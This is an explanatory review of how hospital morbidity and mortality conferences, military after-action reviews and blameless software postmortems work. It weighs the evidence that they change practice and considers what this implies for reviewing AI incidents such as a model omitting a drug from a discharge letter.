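# Structured case review of AI failures: what hospital conferences, after-action reviews and blameless postmortems show

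## What a case review is and how it is supposed to change practice

A case review is a structured meeting, plus the preparation for it, in which people reconstruct a failure or near miss, explain it and decide what to change. Hospitals hold morbidity and mortality conferences, where clinicians regularly review deaths and complications. Armies hold after-action reviews, or debriefs, in which a team compares what it meant to do with what happened. Software companies write blameless postmortems, in which they look for the systemic causes of an outage or fault without punishing individuals. Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence could examine their failures in the same way. No study appears to have measured whether such reviews change practice in AI, so any conclusion about their effect there has to be inferred from the three older forms.

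An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. This wording follows the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares with several others. Harm here covers injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Only some laws and databases count near misses as incidents. A lab is a company that develops AI models, and a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, usually one that somebody else built.

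Suppose a hospital uses a lab's model to draft discharge letters, and one draft omits a blood thinner. If a pharmacist notices, the event is a near miss. If the patient goes home without the drug and has a stroke, the event is an AI incident. The hospital is the deployer in both cases. Counting such cases is harder than counting surgical deaths, because the same model may make the same omission in many hospitals. Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many.

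### Where the three forms come from

The hospital conference goes back to Ernest Amory Codman, a Boston surgeon who opened a small private hospital in 1911 and kept a card on every patient. *A Study in Hospital Efficiency* (Codman, 1918) describes the cards, which recorded the symptoms, the diagnosis that led to treatment, the treatment, any complications, the final diagnosis and the result each year afterwards. When a result fell short, he wrote a code for the cause in the margin. Four codes stood for errors (of skill, judgment, care or equipment, and diagnosis), two for the patient's disease and the patient's refusal of treatment, and one for accidents that nobody knew how to control. His first case was a man of 35 with painful indigestion. Codman operated for a duodenal ulcer, found none, and marked the case as an error of diagnosis, although the man was well three years later.

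Codman estimated that the chief of a 60-bed service could go through the week's cards in an hour, and he wanted a committee of trustees, doctors and the hospital superintendent to make sure this was done. *The End Results of Health Care*, a history of his system, reports that Codman's hospital got few referrals from other doctors and was on average no more than half full. His system consisted of a record and a routine for reading it. The case review meeting developed in surgery and anaesthesia, where, according to *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference*, doctors began to discuss complicated cases openly at regular intervals in the early twentieth century.

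The body that accredits specialist medical training in the United States has required every programme to hold morbidity and mortality conferences since 1983. Their two purposes are education and quality improvement, and the balance differs by department. *At the Crossroad with Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (Xiong, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 38 studies. Among the 25 from surgical fields, education was a goal in 60% and quality improvement in 56%. Among the ten from internal medicine and related fields, education was a goal in 40% and quality improvement in 90%.

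The after-action review replaced a practice that soldiers resented. Until the early 1970s, umpires judged mock battles by factors such as the attackers' numbers, speed and noise, then lectured the participants on their mistakes. Morrison and Meliza (1999), in *Foundations of the After Action Review Process*, trace the change to better records. In 1973 the US Army Research Institute introduced an exercise in which every soldier had a telescope on the rifle and a number on the helmet. A soldier who fired a blank at an opponent reported that opponent's number to a controller, which gave an objective record of who had shot whom. In early trials of such systems, participants gathered unprompted to work out how the battle had gone. By the mid-1970s the institute had a method for these discussions, which drew on the group interviews that the historian S. L. A. Marshall held with soldiers straight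 after combat in the Second World War.

The U.S. Army's *Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013) divides the discussion into four parts: what was supposed to happen, what did happen, what was right or wrong with it, and how to do the task differently next time. Morrison and Meliza illustrate this with an invented tank company. One platoon fails to give covering fire, and the enemy destroys a second platoon as it crosses open ground. In the review, the company finds that the first platoon reached its position late and picks a way to coordinate covering fire with movement. Debriefs of this kind have since spread to aviation, healthcare and the fire service. Allen, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues (2018) report in *Debriefs* that fire departments increasingly encourage crews to hold a short debrief after every call.

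Software engineers put more emphasis on the written document. Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the response, the root causes and the follow-up actions. Teams agree beforehand which incidents require one, such as any loss of data or a fault that the monitoring missed. Senior engineers check the draft before the team circulates it. Google credits healthcare and aviation with the blameless approach, in which writers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted correctly on the information they had. John Allspaw, an engineer at the online marketplace Etsy, gave the practical reason for this approach in Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy*: engineers who expect a reprimand have an incentive to withhold details that would explain the failure.

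Most software teams that follow such guides also hold a meeting. *Step by Step*, a guide from PagerDuty, which sells incident-response software, sets a deadline of three calendar days for the meeting after the most severe incidents. Guides differ on who should run it. *Postmortem Process* gives the job to the incident commander, the person who directed the response. *Debriefing Facilitation Guide* (Allspaw, Evans and Schauenberg, 2016) recommends a facilitator who had no part in the case.

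| | Hospital conference | After-action review | Blameless postmortem |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who attends** | Senior doctors, residents (doctors in specialist training), nurses and other staff | Everyone in a squad or platoon; in larger units sometimes only commanders and other key people | Responders, engineers responsible for the affected services, their manager, a product manager |
| **Who leads** | Most often a senior doctor, with a resident presenting the case | An outside observer or the unit's own leader | The incident commander or a neutral facilitator |
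| **How long** | Usually one hour, where studies report it; typically weekly in surgery and monthly in medicine | 30–45 minutes for a platoon, about 1 hour for a company, about 2 hours for a battalion or above | 30 minutes to 1 hour |
| **What it leaves** | Often recommendations; no standard document | Observers' notes, plans for retraining, revised operating procedures | A written report with causes and follow-up actions |
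| **Sources** | Xiong and colleagues | U.S. Army; Morrison and Meliza | Google; PagerDuty; *Postmortem Process*; Allspaw and colleagues |

### The chain from a case to a change

Codman already had the outline of how a review is meant to work. A hospital must first "admit and record the lack of perfection", then analyse the causes, then act on those it can control. In full, the path has six links:

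1. Someone finds the case.
2. Someone reconstructs the events.
3. The participants explain why the events happened.
4. They turn the explanation into a decision.
5. Someone carries the decision out.
6. Someone checks that the change is in place and works.

If any of the first five links fails, practice does not change, however good the rest of the work is. If only the sixth fails, the change may lapse or not work as intended without anyone noticing.

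This process has known weak points throughout. Xiong and colleagues found that hospital conferences miss complications that other quality databases record, and Sidhu and colleagues know of no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI. Reconstruction suffers when people gather facts haphazardly and from memory, a weakness that *Evolving from Morbidity and Mortality to a Case-based Error Reduction Conference* attributes to the traditional hospital format. Explanation can be thin even in a well-attended meeting. Morrison and Meliza describe an analysis of videotaped reviews from six battalion exercises, which found that people seldom asked for or gave reasons for their actions.

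The later links depend on what happens after the meeting. Churchill, Murphy and Smith (2020), in *Quality Improvement Focused Morbidity and Mortality Rounds*, recommend that every plan have a timeline and a named person to lead it. In an example of a poor postmortem that Google published for teaching, the action items (the specific changes participants decided on) lack core elements. Carrying out a sound decision also takes resources. According to the Army guide, a unit may be unable to retrain on some tasks within the same exercise, and leaders should then reschedule the training. A newer Army manual, announced in the U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025), has a separate chapter on follow-up. Churchill and colleagues write that many hospital conferences routinely fail at monitoring changes.

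Losses along the chain multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six links works 90% of the time, independently of the others. Then about 53% of cases (0.9 to the sixth power) end in a change that somebody has checked. If each link works 80% of the time, the figure is 26%. An organisation can therefore be fairly competent at every stage, and most of its cases can still end without a checked change.

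### Four kinds of outcome

Researchers have used quite different measures to judge whether reviews work. Some survey participants' opinions, such as whether a conference was educational. Others measure learning or task performance, such as how well a team does in its next exercise. Still others count the changes carried out, and a few check whether harms such as cardiac arrests or deaths decreased.

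A good result on one of these measures does not imply a good result on the next. People may value a meeting because it was lively or because colleagues treated them decently, yet remember little of it a month later. Performance is better evidence, but it may improve for other reasons. Morrison and Meliza point out that the early Army studies found the new training programmes effective but did not evaluate the after-action review separately, so the realistic exercises may have caused the improvement. A team can also get better at its task while still using the faulty procedure or equipment that led to the original failure.

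Counting completed changes comes closer to measuring what a review is meant to achieve, and Churchill and colleagues mention the ratio of implemented to proposed changes as a possible proxy for effectiveness. But a completed change may be useless or even harmful. Allspaw and colleagues warn of the "dashboard trap", in which a team responds to an outage by adding another graph to the many that engineers already have to watch. This completes the action item but makes the next warning sign harder to spot.

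Reducing harm is the most important outcome and the hardest to demonstrate, because most of the events reviewed are rare. If an accident happens at random twice a year on average, about one year in seven will pass without one by chance, so a quiet year after a review is weak evidence that the review worked. Harm rates also change with new staff, new equipment and other safety programmes. *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* cites the difficulty of separating the meeting's effect from everything else as a reason why objective measures are lacking.

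### Who learns from the meeting

Google and Etsy disagree about what a postmortem is for. Google's engineers write one mainly to get preventive actions in place. At Etsy, Allspaw and colleagues want staff to learn how their coworkers normally do the work. They treat fixes as one result among several and say outright that producing recommendations is not the goal. Etsy's position makes sense when the people who run the system attend the review. It also fits surgery. The surgeon who erred attends the conference, hears the case analyzed and may operate differently the following week, even if nobody records a decision. Residents in the audience may also change how they operate for the rest of their careers.

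An AI model does not learn from the discussion, so the model that left the blood thinner out of the discharge letter will draft the next letter the same way until someone changes the model or its surroundings. The people present do learn, and doctors who have heard about the case may read drafts more closely for a while, but that protects only the patients whose letters those doctors read. A lab or deployer therefore seems to gain less than a surgical department from a good discussion that ends without a decision, and more seems to depend on the last three links of the chain.

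A lab that corrects its model can pass the correction to every hospital that uses the model, whereas one surgeon's lesson stays largely with that surgeon. The hospital in the example usually cannot retrain the model, but it can rewrite the instructions it gives the model, have a pharmacist check every letter, or stop using the system for patients on certain drugs.

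## Whether hospital morbidity and mortality conferences change care

Doctors have held morbidity and mortality conferences for about a century, but nobody has yet shown convincingly that they reduce harm to patients. There is better evidence that conferences lead to more changes when departments give them a fixed structure and tie them to a committee that can act. Most studies compare one format with another, or the same department at different times. Comparing hospitals that hold conferences with hospitals that do not would tell researchers more, but American training programmes must all hold them, so few suitable departments are without one.

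### What the systematic reviews found

Xiong and colleagues classed only seven of the 38 studies they reviewed as interventional, meaning that the researchers changed something and looked at the result. Thirty-four of the 38 came from academic centres, so the findings may not hold for smaller hospitals.

In *Systematic review of Morbidity and Mortality meeting standardisation*, Steel, Janda and colleagues (2024) asked whether a standard format improves learning, hospital systems, staff engagement and safety culture. Their search ran from October 2012, where an earlier search ended, to February 2021. Of the 16 studies included, 13 used surveys, mostly of people who ran or attended the meetings. The reviewers concluded that the evidence is insufficient to guide best practice.

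That verdict leaves open whether conferences protect patients. Steel and colleagues excluded studies that measured clinical results, such as deaths, because they were asking how conferences work, and they did not grade the quality of the studies they kept. They also raise the possibility that engaged staff and a supportive culture may be what makes a good conference possible. In that case, a survey that finds all three together cannot show that the conference produced the other two.

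*Informing best practice for conducting morbidity and mortality reviews* (Joseph, Garrubba and Melder, 2017) is more favourable. It covers 31 documents, 11 of them from outside the peer-reviewed literature, and concludes that morbidity and mortality reviews lower gross mortality, the share of patients who die, unadjusted for how ill they were. Only five studies looked at mortality. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this improvement is observational, without random assignment, and that they searched only one academic database. They differ from Steel's team largely because the two papers included different kinds of study, so the dispute about harm depends on a handful of papers.

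Reviews confined to surgery also found limited evidence. *Morbidity and mortality conferences in general surgery* (Slater, Sekhon and colleagues, 2020) found 21 studies that tested a change of format. Most took place in one department, and the most common measure was a self-report questionnaire. *Perioperative Team-Based Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (Samost-Williams, Rosen and colleagues, 2023) found seven studies of conferences that bring surgeons together with other specialists or with nurses. None of the seven had a control group for patients or improvement projects.

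Beaulieu-Jones, Wilson and Howard (2023), in *Defining a high-quality and effective morbidity and mortality conference*, identified four recurring themes in the literature: preparation, a balance between presentation and discussion, formal channels for improvement and education, and an emphasis on safety culture. This is reasonable advice for designing a meeting, but studies without a comparison group cannot show how much any of the four contributes to patient safety.

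### Better meetings and more action items

The clearest support for changing the conference's format comes from studies with control groups. A systematic review limited to such studies found 19, in which hospitals had updated the conference's objectives, standardised parts of it or attached it to a formal quality committee. These changes were associated with more discussion of safety and more improvement projects carried out. Effects on education were inconsistent, perhaps because the studies used methods poorly suited to measuring it. *Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (2016), a narrative review of 32 articles, also linked structured discussion and follow-up to a better chance of changing the system.

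The largest single example comes from a teaching hospital in Ottawa. Kwok, Calder and colleagues (2017), in *Implementation of a structured hospital-wide morbidity and mortality rounds model*, introduced one format across 24 clinical groups with 1,584 physicians. The model has five parts:

- choosing suitable cases
- analysing both errors of thinking and faults in the system
- including several professions
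- spreading the lessons
- having a route by which recommendations lead to action

The team scored each group's meetings out of 24 for how well they followed these elements. The median score rose from 12 to 20. In online surveys, participants reported more frequent discussion of system problems, with the figure rising from 42% to 62%. The researchers traced 45 action items to the conferences after the change and none before it.

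The score is weak evidence of effectiveness because the team built it from the elements it had asked departments to adopt. A higher score shows that departments complied. The action items are better evidence, since a hospital has to decide on changes before it can make them. But 45 items across 24 groups is fewer than two per group, and a hospital will count more decisions once it starts recording them. The main results do not include deaths or complications.

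Smaller projects have done more to track whether hospitals carry out what their conferences decide. Samost-Williams and colleagues describe an American academic hospital that held quarterly conferences, each built on a root cause analysis (a formal method for tracing an event to conditions that can be changed). In 21 months, staff discussed 11 cases and developed 23 improvement projects, of which they completed 15. That is a good completion rate, but the study did not compare it with what the hospital would have done without the conferences.

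More recent work often measures only the meeting itself. Dermody, Thorne and Morrison (2025), in *Improving the quality of surgical morbidity and mortality conference*, gave presenters at an American academic hospital a standard template, then compared presentations before and after on eight aspects of quality. Better presentations may well help people explain a failure, but the comparison did not measure whether anyone then acted on the explanation.

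### Studies that counted deaths and complications

A few teams measured harm to patients, and several reported large falls. Xiong and colleagues highlight two of these studies. In an intensive care study by Kirschenbaum's team, cardiac arrests fell from 3.1 to 0.6 per 1,000 and deaths fell from 34 to 24 per 1,000 after the hospital introduced a conference. Antonacci's team reported a 40% fall in gross mortality over four years, with rigorous case reporting.

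Neither result shows the effect of the conference alone. Kirschenbaum's team combined the meeting with an audit of patients, and staff may have responded to the audit. Antonacci's programme, as Slater and colleagues describe it, covered three hospitals and an outpatient facility and sent surgeons report cards on adverse events that stemmed from poor quality of care. It also led to restricted or withdrawn operating privileges for 3% of surgeons. If those surgeons had unusually poor results, limiting their operations could have lowered mortality even if no one learned from the discussions. Slater and colleagues add that the study had no comparison with the period before the programme.

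Samost-Williams and colleagues report a similar case in heart surgery, at a community hospital in the northern United States that began monthly conferences as part of a wider improvement project. Its rating from a national surgical society rose from one star to three. A nurse coordinator made sure staff carried out the agreed changes, and the hospital credited the better rating to closer adherence to proven practices. The hospital may have adopted protocols through the conferences, but the study cannot show whether it could have done so just as well without them.

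**Leaks after bowel surgery.** *Morbidity and mortality conference as part of PDCA cycle* (Vogel, Vassilev and Kruse, 2011) gives the fullest account of a conference leading to a change and of staff checking that change. It followed 637 operations in a German surgical department in which surgeons removed a section of bowel and joined the ends. If the join leaks, the patient can develop a dangerous infection. The department used a "plan, do, check, act" (PDCA) cycle, in which it recorded every leak, discussed cases in monthly conferences and set a new rule when the figures were poor.

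| Year | Operations | Leaks | Rate | What the department did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 102 | 5 | 4.9% | Found 18 different ways of stitching the join |
| 2005 | 115 | 9 | 7.8% | Stopped using a single continuous layer of stitches |
| 2006 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | Required a check of the blood supply before joining |
| 2007 | 104 | 5 | 4.8% | Let only two surgeons operate on the rectum |
| 2008 | 113 | 2 | 1.8% | Continued teaching and checking |
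| 2009 | 103 | 2 | 1.9% | Continued teaching and checking |

The first rule seemed well founded, since three of the four leaking joins the team examined from 2004 had the single continuous layer. Surgeons followed it in 98.4% of operations in 2005, but leaks increased. The department would have recorded a success if it had counted only completed action items, but it also counted leaks, so it looked for another cause.

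Leaks fell from 18 in 317 operations (5.7%) in the first three years to 9 in 320 (2.8%) in the next three. Vogel and colleagues report a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, but an ordinary two-sided chi-squared test on the same counts gives about 0.07. The size of the fall also depends heavily on 2005, which may have been an unlucky year. Without it, the earlier rate is 4.5%. When an unusually bad period prompts a reform, the next period tends to be better even if the reform does nothing, an effect called regression to the mean.

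The improvement probably wasn't due to lower-risk patients, since the later group included more smokers and more people with weakened immune systems, and their operations took longer. But several measures overlapped, including the restriction to two experienced surgeons, and the study had no comparison hospital to show whether leaks were falling elsewhere too. It is therefore only modest evidence that conferences prevent leaks, though it is a good model of how to follow up a decision.

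Elmenshawy, Fayed and colleagues (conference abstract in *ESICM LIVES 2016*) followed 4,589 patients over about four years in two 15-bed intensive care units in Alexandria, Egypt. Staff held 18 morbidity and mortality conferences, discussed 36 deaths and made 96 recommendations. Mortality fell from 44.2% to 25.1% in one unit, but only from 21% to 20.5% in the other.

The pattern fits the idea that conferences work when people act on them. Staff in the unit that improved discussed 28 deaths and carried out 80% of the recommendations, while staff in the other unit discussed 8 deaths and carried out 60%. But a fall of 19 percentage points in mortality means that about one in five patients admitted survived who would previously have died, and few intensive care treatments achieve anything like that. A change in which patients the unit admitted could produce such a drop much more easily, and the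 researchers did not control for it. The unit with 44% mortality also had more room to improve, and its mortality was more likely to regress to the mean if that figure was unusually high for it.

The team kept recording mortality after the conference period ended. In the improved unit it rose only a little, to 28.3%, which could mean that the changes lasted or that the mix of patients had changed permanently. In the other unit it rose to 25.2%, higher than before the conferences began. The mortality figures alone don't show that the conferences caused deaths in the second unit or prevented them in the first.

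Random assignment deals with most of these problems. Schmitt, Roessler and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of clinical peer review on mortality in patients*, ran a randomised trial of peer review, a practice similar to the hospital conference in which doctors from other hospitals go through cases with the local staff. Earlier observational studies had reported falling mortality after such reviews, and Joseph and colleagues had relied partly on one of them. The trial took the 60 hospitals with the highest death rates among ventilated patients in a German quality network and randomly assigned half of them to receive a peer review.

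Hospitals chosen for their high mortality tend to improve on their own, but in this study that tendency affected both groups alike. The change in mortality did not differ significantly between the groups. This is the best-designed study of the question, and it is evidence against the large effects in the before-and-after reports. It does not rule out a benefit from conferences, because a visit by outsiders differs from a regular meeting of a hospital's own staff, and either may have little effect on deaths among very ill patients.

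### How many patients a fair test needs

Even a conference that works could easily appear to fail, because serious harm is uncommon. Suppose that 1% of a ward's patients suffer a certain adverse event, and that good reviews would reduce this to 0.7%. That would be a worthwhile result, a fall of nearly a third. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of patients they need in each group is then approximately:

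n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.01, p₂ is 0.007, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for the chosen false-alarm risk and power. The formula gives about 14,700 patients in each group. A ward that treats 2,000 patients a year would need over seven years to see that many, so a comparison before and after the reform would require almost 15 years of data.

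Most departments cannot wait that long. If the ward compares one year before with one year after, the study has 80% power only if the event rate falls by about 70%. A real fall of 30% would reach statistical significance only about one time in six, and only if chance made it look nearly twice as large as it was. Journals also tend to prefer positive results, so we would expect small published studies to report dramatic improvements even if the true benefit were modest.

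Pooling wards shortens the wait but increases the number of patients needed. Patients on one ward share doctors, equipment and habits, so 2,000 patients from a single ward provide less information than 2,000 from many. The required number of patients is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ measures how alike patients on the same ward are. With 2,000 patients per ward and a ρ of only 0.001, the factor is about 3. A one-year trial would then need roughly 22 wards in each group.

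Conferences also affect the measurement of harm, because a department that improves its reviews may find more harm simply by looking harder. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring harm with data that the conference does not influence, such as death records.

Sample size may be less of an obstacle for AI, although this is an inference. Suppose a group of hospitals uses a model to draft 1,000 discharge letters a day, and a program can check each draft against the patient's list of medicines. The group would collect 14,700 letters in about 15 days. It could also send a random half of the letters through a corrected version of the system and compare the two versions over the same period, which avoids the weaknesses of a before-and-after study. Strokes among patients would still be rare and hard to count.

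This kind of experiment would show whether one correction works. To test whether case reviews are worth holding, a lab or deployer would have to compare teams that hold them with teams that do not, and it has far fewer teams than letters to compare.

### Teaching trainees and improving the system

Education and quality improvement, the conference's two purposes, each came up in 12 of the 16 studies that Steel and colleagues reviewed. Several studies reported that the two purposes conflict, and Steel and colleagues call it ambitious to assume that a conference can achieve both.

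The conflict is partly over which cases to discuss. A rare disease with a misleading first symptom is an excellent lesson for residents, but the hospital may have nothing to fix. A case in which a patient received a drug late because the pharmacy closes at six teaches little medicine, but the same delay may affect someone every week. The conference has only an hour, so discussing one case leaves less time for the other.

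Who runs the conference also matters. Steel and colleagues cite a survey by Aaronson's team of 151 American training programmes in emergency medicine, which found that education departments often still ran the conferences and had not connected them well with the hospital's improvement work. Anderson's team surveyed 129 surgical departments in the United States and Canada and suggested that the emphasis on teaching leads departments to neglect record-keeping and reporting. A teacher can consider the job finished once the residents understand the case, even though most of the work of improving care still remains.

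*Lessons from morbidity and mortality conferences* reports that learning tends to centre on technical performance during the operation, and that departments struggle to sustain lessons about the wider system. At the two hospitals in *Best practices for morbidity and mortality conferences*, participants found the meeting well focused on education, but it fell short of their expectations for improving care. Changing a rota or an ordering system, unlike changing one's own technique, requires the agreement of people who may not have been at the meeting.

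Other evidence suggests that the two aims, education and improvement, can coexist. Xiong and colleagues consider them often complementary and describe a study by Szostek's team of a hospital that added an audit of system faults to its conference. The share rating the meeting as educational rose from 61% to 95%. Deshpande's team, cited by Steel and colleagues, found that standard procedures could support improvement without harming education. Such ratings show that residents did not resent discussing systems, but they are poor evidence of how much anyone learned. Medical education research cited by Xiong and colleagues also found that teachers and students valued different things in the same conference.

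Learning is easier to measure than harm, because every participant can take a test. Slater and colleagues' review describes a study by Lewis's team in which one surgical department randomly assigned people to attend conferences in person or by video. The two groups did not differ significantly in what they learned, although the test may have had too few questions to detect a difference. Few other studies in the review tested knowledge directly.

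Teaching the people who attend a conference also leaves out the rest of the staff. Goodall, Williamson and colleagues (2016), in the same collection as the Alexandria study, asked 33 critical care staff at an English hospital about the latest investigations into two kinds of hospital infection. Fewer than a third knew what either investigation had found, although the hospital had published the results of both.

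The conflict seems to come mainly from limited time and from who runs the meeting, so a hospital could ease it by holding separate sessions or by making someone outside the teaching programme responsible for the resulting changes. When Chiang's team moved a conference's focus from education to systems, they had to build consensus between clinicians and executives who wanted different things from it. A lab or deployer starting case reviews has no century-old teaching meeting to convert, so it could probably decide at the outset which meetings are for training staff and which are for changing the system, though no one has yet tested whether that separation helps.

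## Whether after-action reviews and software postmortems improve performance

After-action reviews have much stronger experimental support than hospital conferences. Researchers can give two groups of teams the same exercise, let only one group discuss it afterwards, and see which does better next time. Across dozens of such studies, people who held reviews improved considerably more on average. But most of the studies used training tasks that participants soon repeated, while an organisation that reviews a serious failure hopes to prevent it from happening again. Results from hospital resuscitation teams are less consistent, and software companies' accounts of their postmortems are encouraging but include few measurements.

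### What the effect size means

Studies of reviews measure performance in different units, such as points in a simulator or an expert's rating. To combine them, researchers convert each result into a standardised effect size, d:

d = (average score with reviews − average score without) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If teams without reviews average 60 points, teams with reviews average 68 and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.8.

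Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, pooled 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found an overall improvement of 0.79 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, the average team that held reviews does better than about 79% of teams that didn't, but a randomly chosen team without reviews would still outperform a randomly chosen team with them about 29% of the time.

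An earlier meta-analysis, from 2013, combined 46 samples with 2,136 participating individuals or teams and found a d of 0.67. At that d, the average debriefed team would rank at about the 75th percentile of teams without debriefs, 25 percentile points above the middle. People often quote this result as a 25% improvement, as Allen and colleagues do when they write that good debriefs can improve team effectiveness by that much, but the team's score need not be 25% higher. In the example above, a d of 0.67 would add 6.7 points to an average of 60, a gain of 11%. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the gain would be only 3%.

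d also depends on how much the teams' scores vary. A review that adds five points produces a d of 1 if the standard deviation is 5, but 0.33 if it is 15. Experimenters often recruit similar people and give them identical tasks, which keeps the spread of scores small. Working teams differ more in experience, staffing and the problems they face, so the same gain can produce a much larger d in a laboratory than in a workplace.

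### How far to trust the averages

Three of the 46 samples in the 2013 analysis had effects between 2.8 and 4.7, far larger than a manager should expect from a short meeting. Without them, the average effect falls to 0.54, which would put the average team that held a review ahead of about 71% of teams that did not. That is still a useful improvement from discussions that averaged 18 minutes.

The average effect was also larger when researchers used subjective ratings (d = 1.07) than when they used objective measures (d = 0.58). Raters who know a team has just held a review may expect it to do better and score it higher. Participants who rate themselves may also feel more capable after talking a task through, whether or not they are.

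The two meta-analyses are hard to compare because the 2013 paper counted only performance, while Keiser and Arthur's figure covers several ways of evaluating training. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews*, a summary of this research by an American centre that studies the child welfare workforce, reports benefits for attitudes such as satisfaction and confidence, knowledge and teamwork, as well as performance. The rise from 0.67 to 0.79 is therefore not evidence that newer studies found larger gains on the task itself.

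Many of the studies in the 2013 paper did not assign participants at random, so some of the teams that held reviews may have been better to begin with. Others compared teams with their own earlier scores, which tend to rise with practice. But the average effect was about the same in studies with a separate control group (0.72) as in those without one (0.63), so practice probably doesn't explain most of the effect. The paper's checks found no sign that journals had favoured positive results, but only two of the 31 studies were unpublished, which is too few to be sure.

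Both averages also describe reviews that researchers took some care over. To enter the 2013 analysis, a debrief had to involve participants actively, aim to improve rather than punish, concern a specific event, and use more than one source of information. A meeting where a manager tells a team what it did wrong would not have qualified. Allen and colleagues warn that a poor debrief can entrench a false account of the event and leave nobody feeling responsible for the problem. An organisation can't assume that just holding review meetings will bring the average benefit.

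### Simulated tasks and rare failures

Forty of the 46 samples in the 2013 analysis came from simulations and six from real work. The six gave an average d of 0.56, about the same as the simulations once the three extreme samples are left out. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only 348 participants. QIC-WD notes that most of the rigorous later studies also took place in training, and that more are needed in workplaces.

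The 2013 paper included only studies that measured performance before and after the debrief, so participants had to do the same task or a similar one at least twice. Participants held about three debriefs on average. A crew practising resuscitation on a manikin can apply what it has learned the same afternoon, but a company that has lost a customer database may not face the same situation for ten years, by which time most of the people at the review will have left.

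Few studies have tested whether the benefit lasts even a few months. Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues (2022), in *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance*, randomly assigned students in Chile to train with or without reviews on a computer game about escaping from a burning building. After each of four practice sessions, the review group spent ten minutes answering questions about their goal, their result, what had helped or hindered them and what they would do next. The others read unrelated literature. About 12 weeks later, 84 of the students returned and played a new version set in a hotel.

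The students who had held reviews were much more confident that they understood the task (d = 0.8 to 1.0 on a questionnaire about their own learning). After the break, their performance fell slightly more than the other group's and recovered slightly faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. The reviews had not significantly sped up learning during training either, possibly because everyone saw their score on the screen after each session, which gave the comparison group some feedback too. Since there was little extra skill to forget, the experiment is a weak test of how long a real benefit lasts, but it is a good example of confidence and performance diverging.

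Muñoz and colleagues describe one earlier trial with a positive result. Morgan's team trained anaesthetists to manage critical cases in a realistic simulator. Six to nine months later, the debriefed anaesthetists scored 3.5% higher than before, while the comparison group's scores had not changed. The improvement was small, but it followed a single practice session.

In most of these experiments, the people who discuss what went wrong in a task are the ones who perform it next, often within the hour. They decide what to change and do it themselves, without having to request a budget, persuade another department or brief a colleague who missed the meeting. A d of 0.79 is therefore weak evidence of how often a large company would get through those steps.

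By inference, the results apply best to the people who respond to AI incidents. A lab could rehearse discovering that a model is leaking customers' data, have the staff on duty decide whether to shut it down, and review their response before repeating the exercise. That team would resemble those in the experiments and would probably get faster and better coordinated. The studies give much less reason to expect a review to prevent such leaks, because that depends on engineers changing the system afterwards.

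### Debriefing after cardiac arrests

Cardiac arrests in hospital let researchers test reviews on real emergencies. They are common enough to study, the same staff may attend several in a month, and modern defibrillators record how well the staff perform.

*Improving In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Process and Outcomes With Performance Debriefing* (Edelson, Litzinger and colleagues, 2008) describes weekly 45-minute sessions for the trainee doctors on the resuscitation teams at a university hospital in Chicago. Each session covered two to four recent arrests, using slides made from the defibrillator's recordings. One slide shows a rescuer pressing too lightly on the chest while the machine repeatedly prompts for deeper compressions. Compared with the period before the sessions, average compression depth rose from 44 to 50 millimetres, and the share of time without compressions fell from 20% to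 13%.

*Interdisciplinary ICU Cardiac Arrest Debriefing Improves Survival Outcomes* (Wolfe, Zebuhr and colleagues, 2014) describes debriefings in the intensive care unit of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Wolfe and colleagues invited all the unit's doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists, whether or not they had been at the arrest, and about 25 people came to each session. Earlier programmes had mostly debriefed the doctors who led the response, which Wolfe and colleagues argue left out other staff who were likely to be at the next arrest. Among children aged eight and over, the share of 30-second periods in which chest compressions met all four quality standards rose from 29% to 61%.

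| | Edelson and colleagues: before | With debriefing | Wolfe and colleagues: before | With debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Patients** | 101 | 123 | 52 | 42 |
| **Heartbeat restored for at least 20 minutes** | 44.6% | 59.4% | 72% | 81% |
| **Survived to leave hospital** | 8.9% | 7.4% | 33% | 52% |
| **Survived with a good neurological outcome** | – | – | 29% | 50% |

(The Philadelphia figures for restored heartbeat count every arrest, including repeat arrests in the same child.)

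Both hospitals improved their resuscitation technique, but the results for patients are harder to interpret. In Chicago, more patients' hearts restarted, but only about nine patients in each period lived to leave hospital, so few that the study could have missed a worthwhile improvement in survival. New international guidelines had come out just before the sessions began, and each session included some teaching. The share of trainees who knew the new defibrillation procedure rose from 38% to 93% over a month's rotation, so part of the improvement may have come from learning the guidelines rather than from reviewing cases.

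The Philadelphia result is fragile. Survival to discharge, the researchers' chosen main outcome, did not improve significantly (p = 0.054). Survival with a good neurological outcome did (p = 0.036), rising from 15 of 52 children to 21 of 42, but if one fewer child had done well in the second period, the p-value would have been about 0.06. The two groups also differed. More children in the earlier group were already on drugs to support their circulation, which suggests they were sicker, while more in the later group had heart rhythms with a poor outlook. After adjustment for such differences, the estimated improvement in the odds of a good outcome ranged from almost nothing to more than sevenfold.

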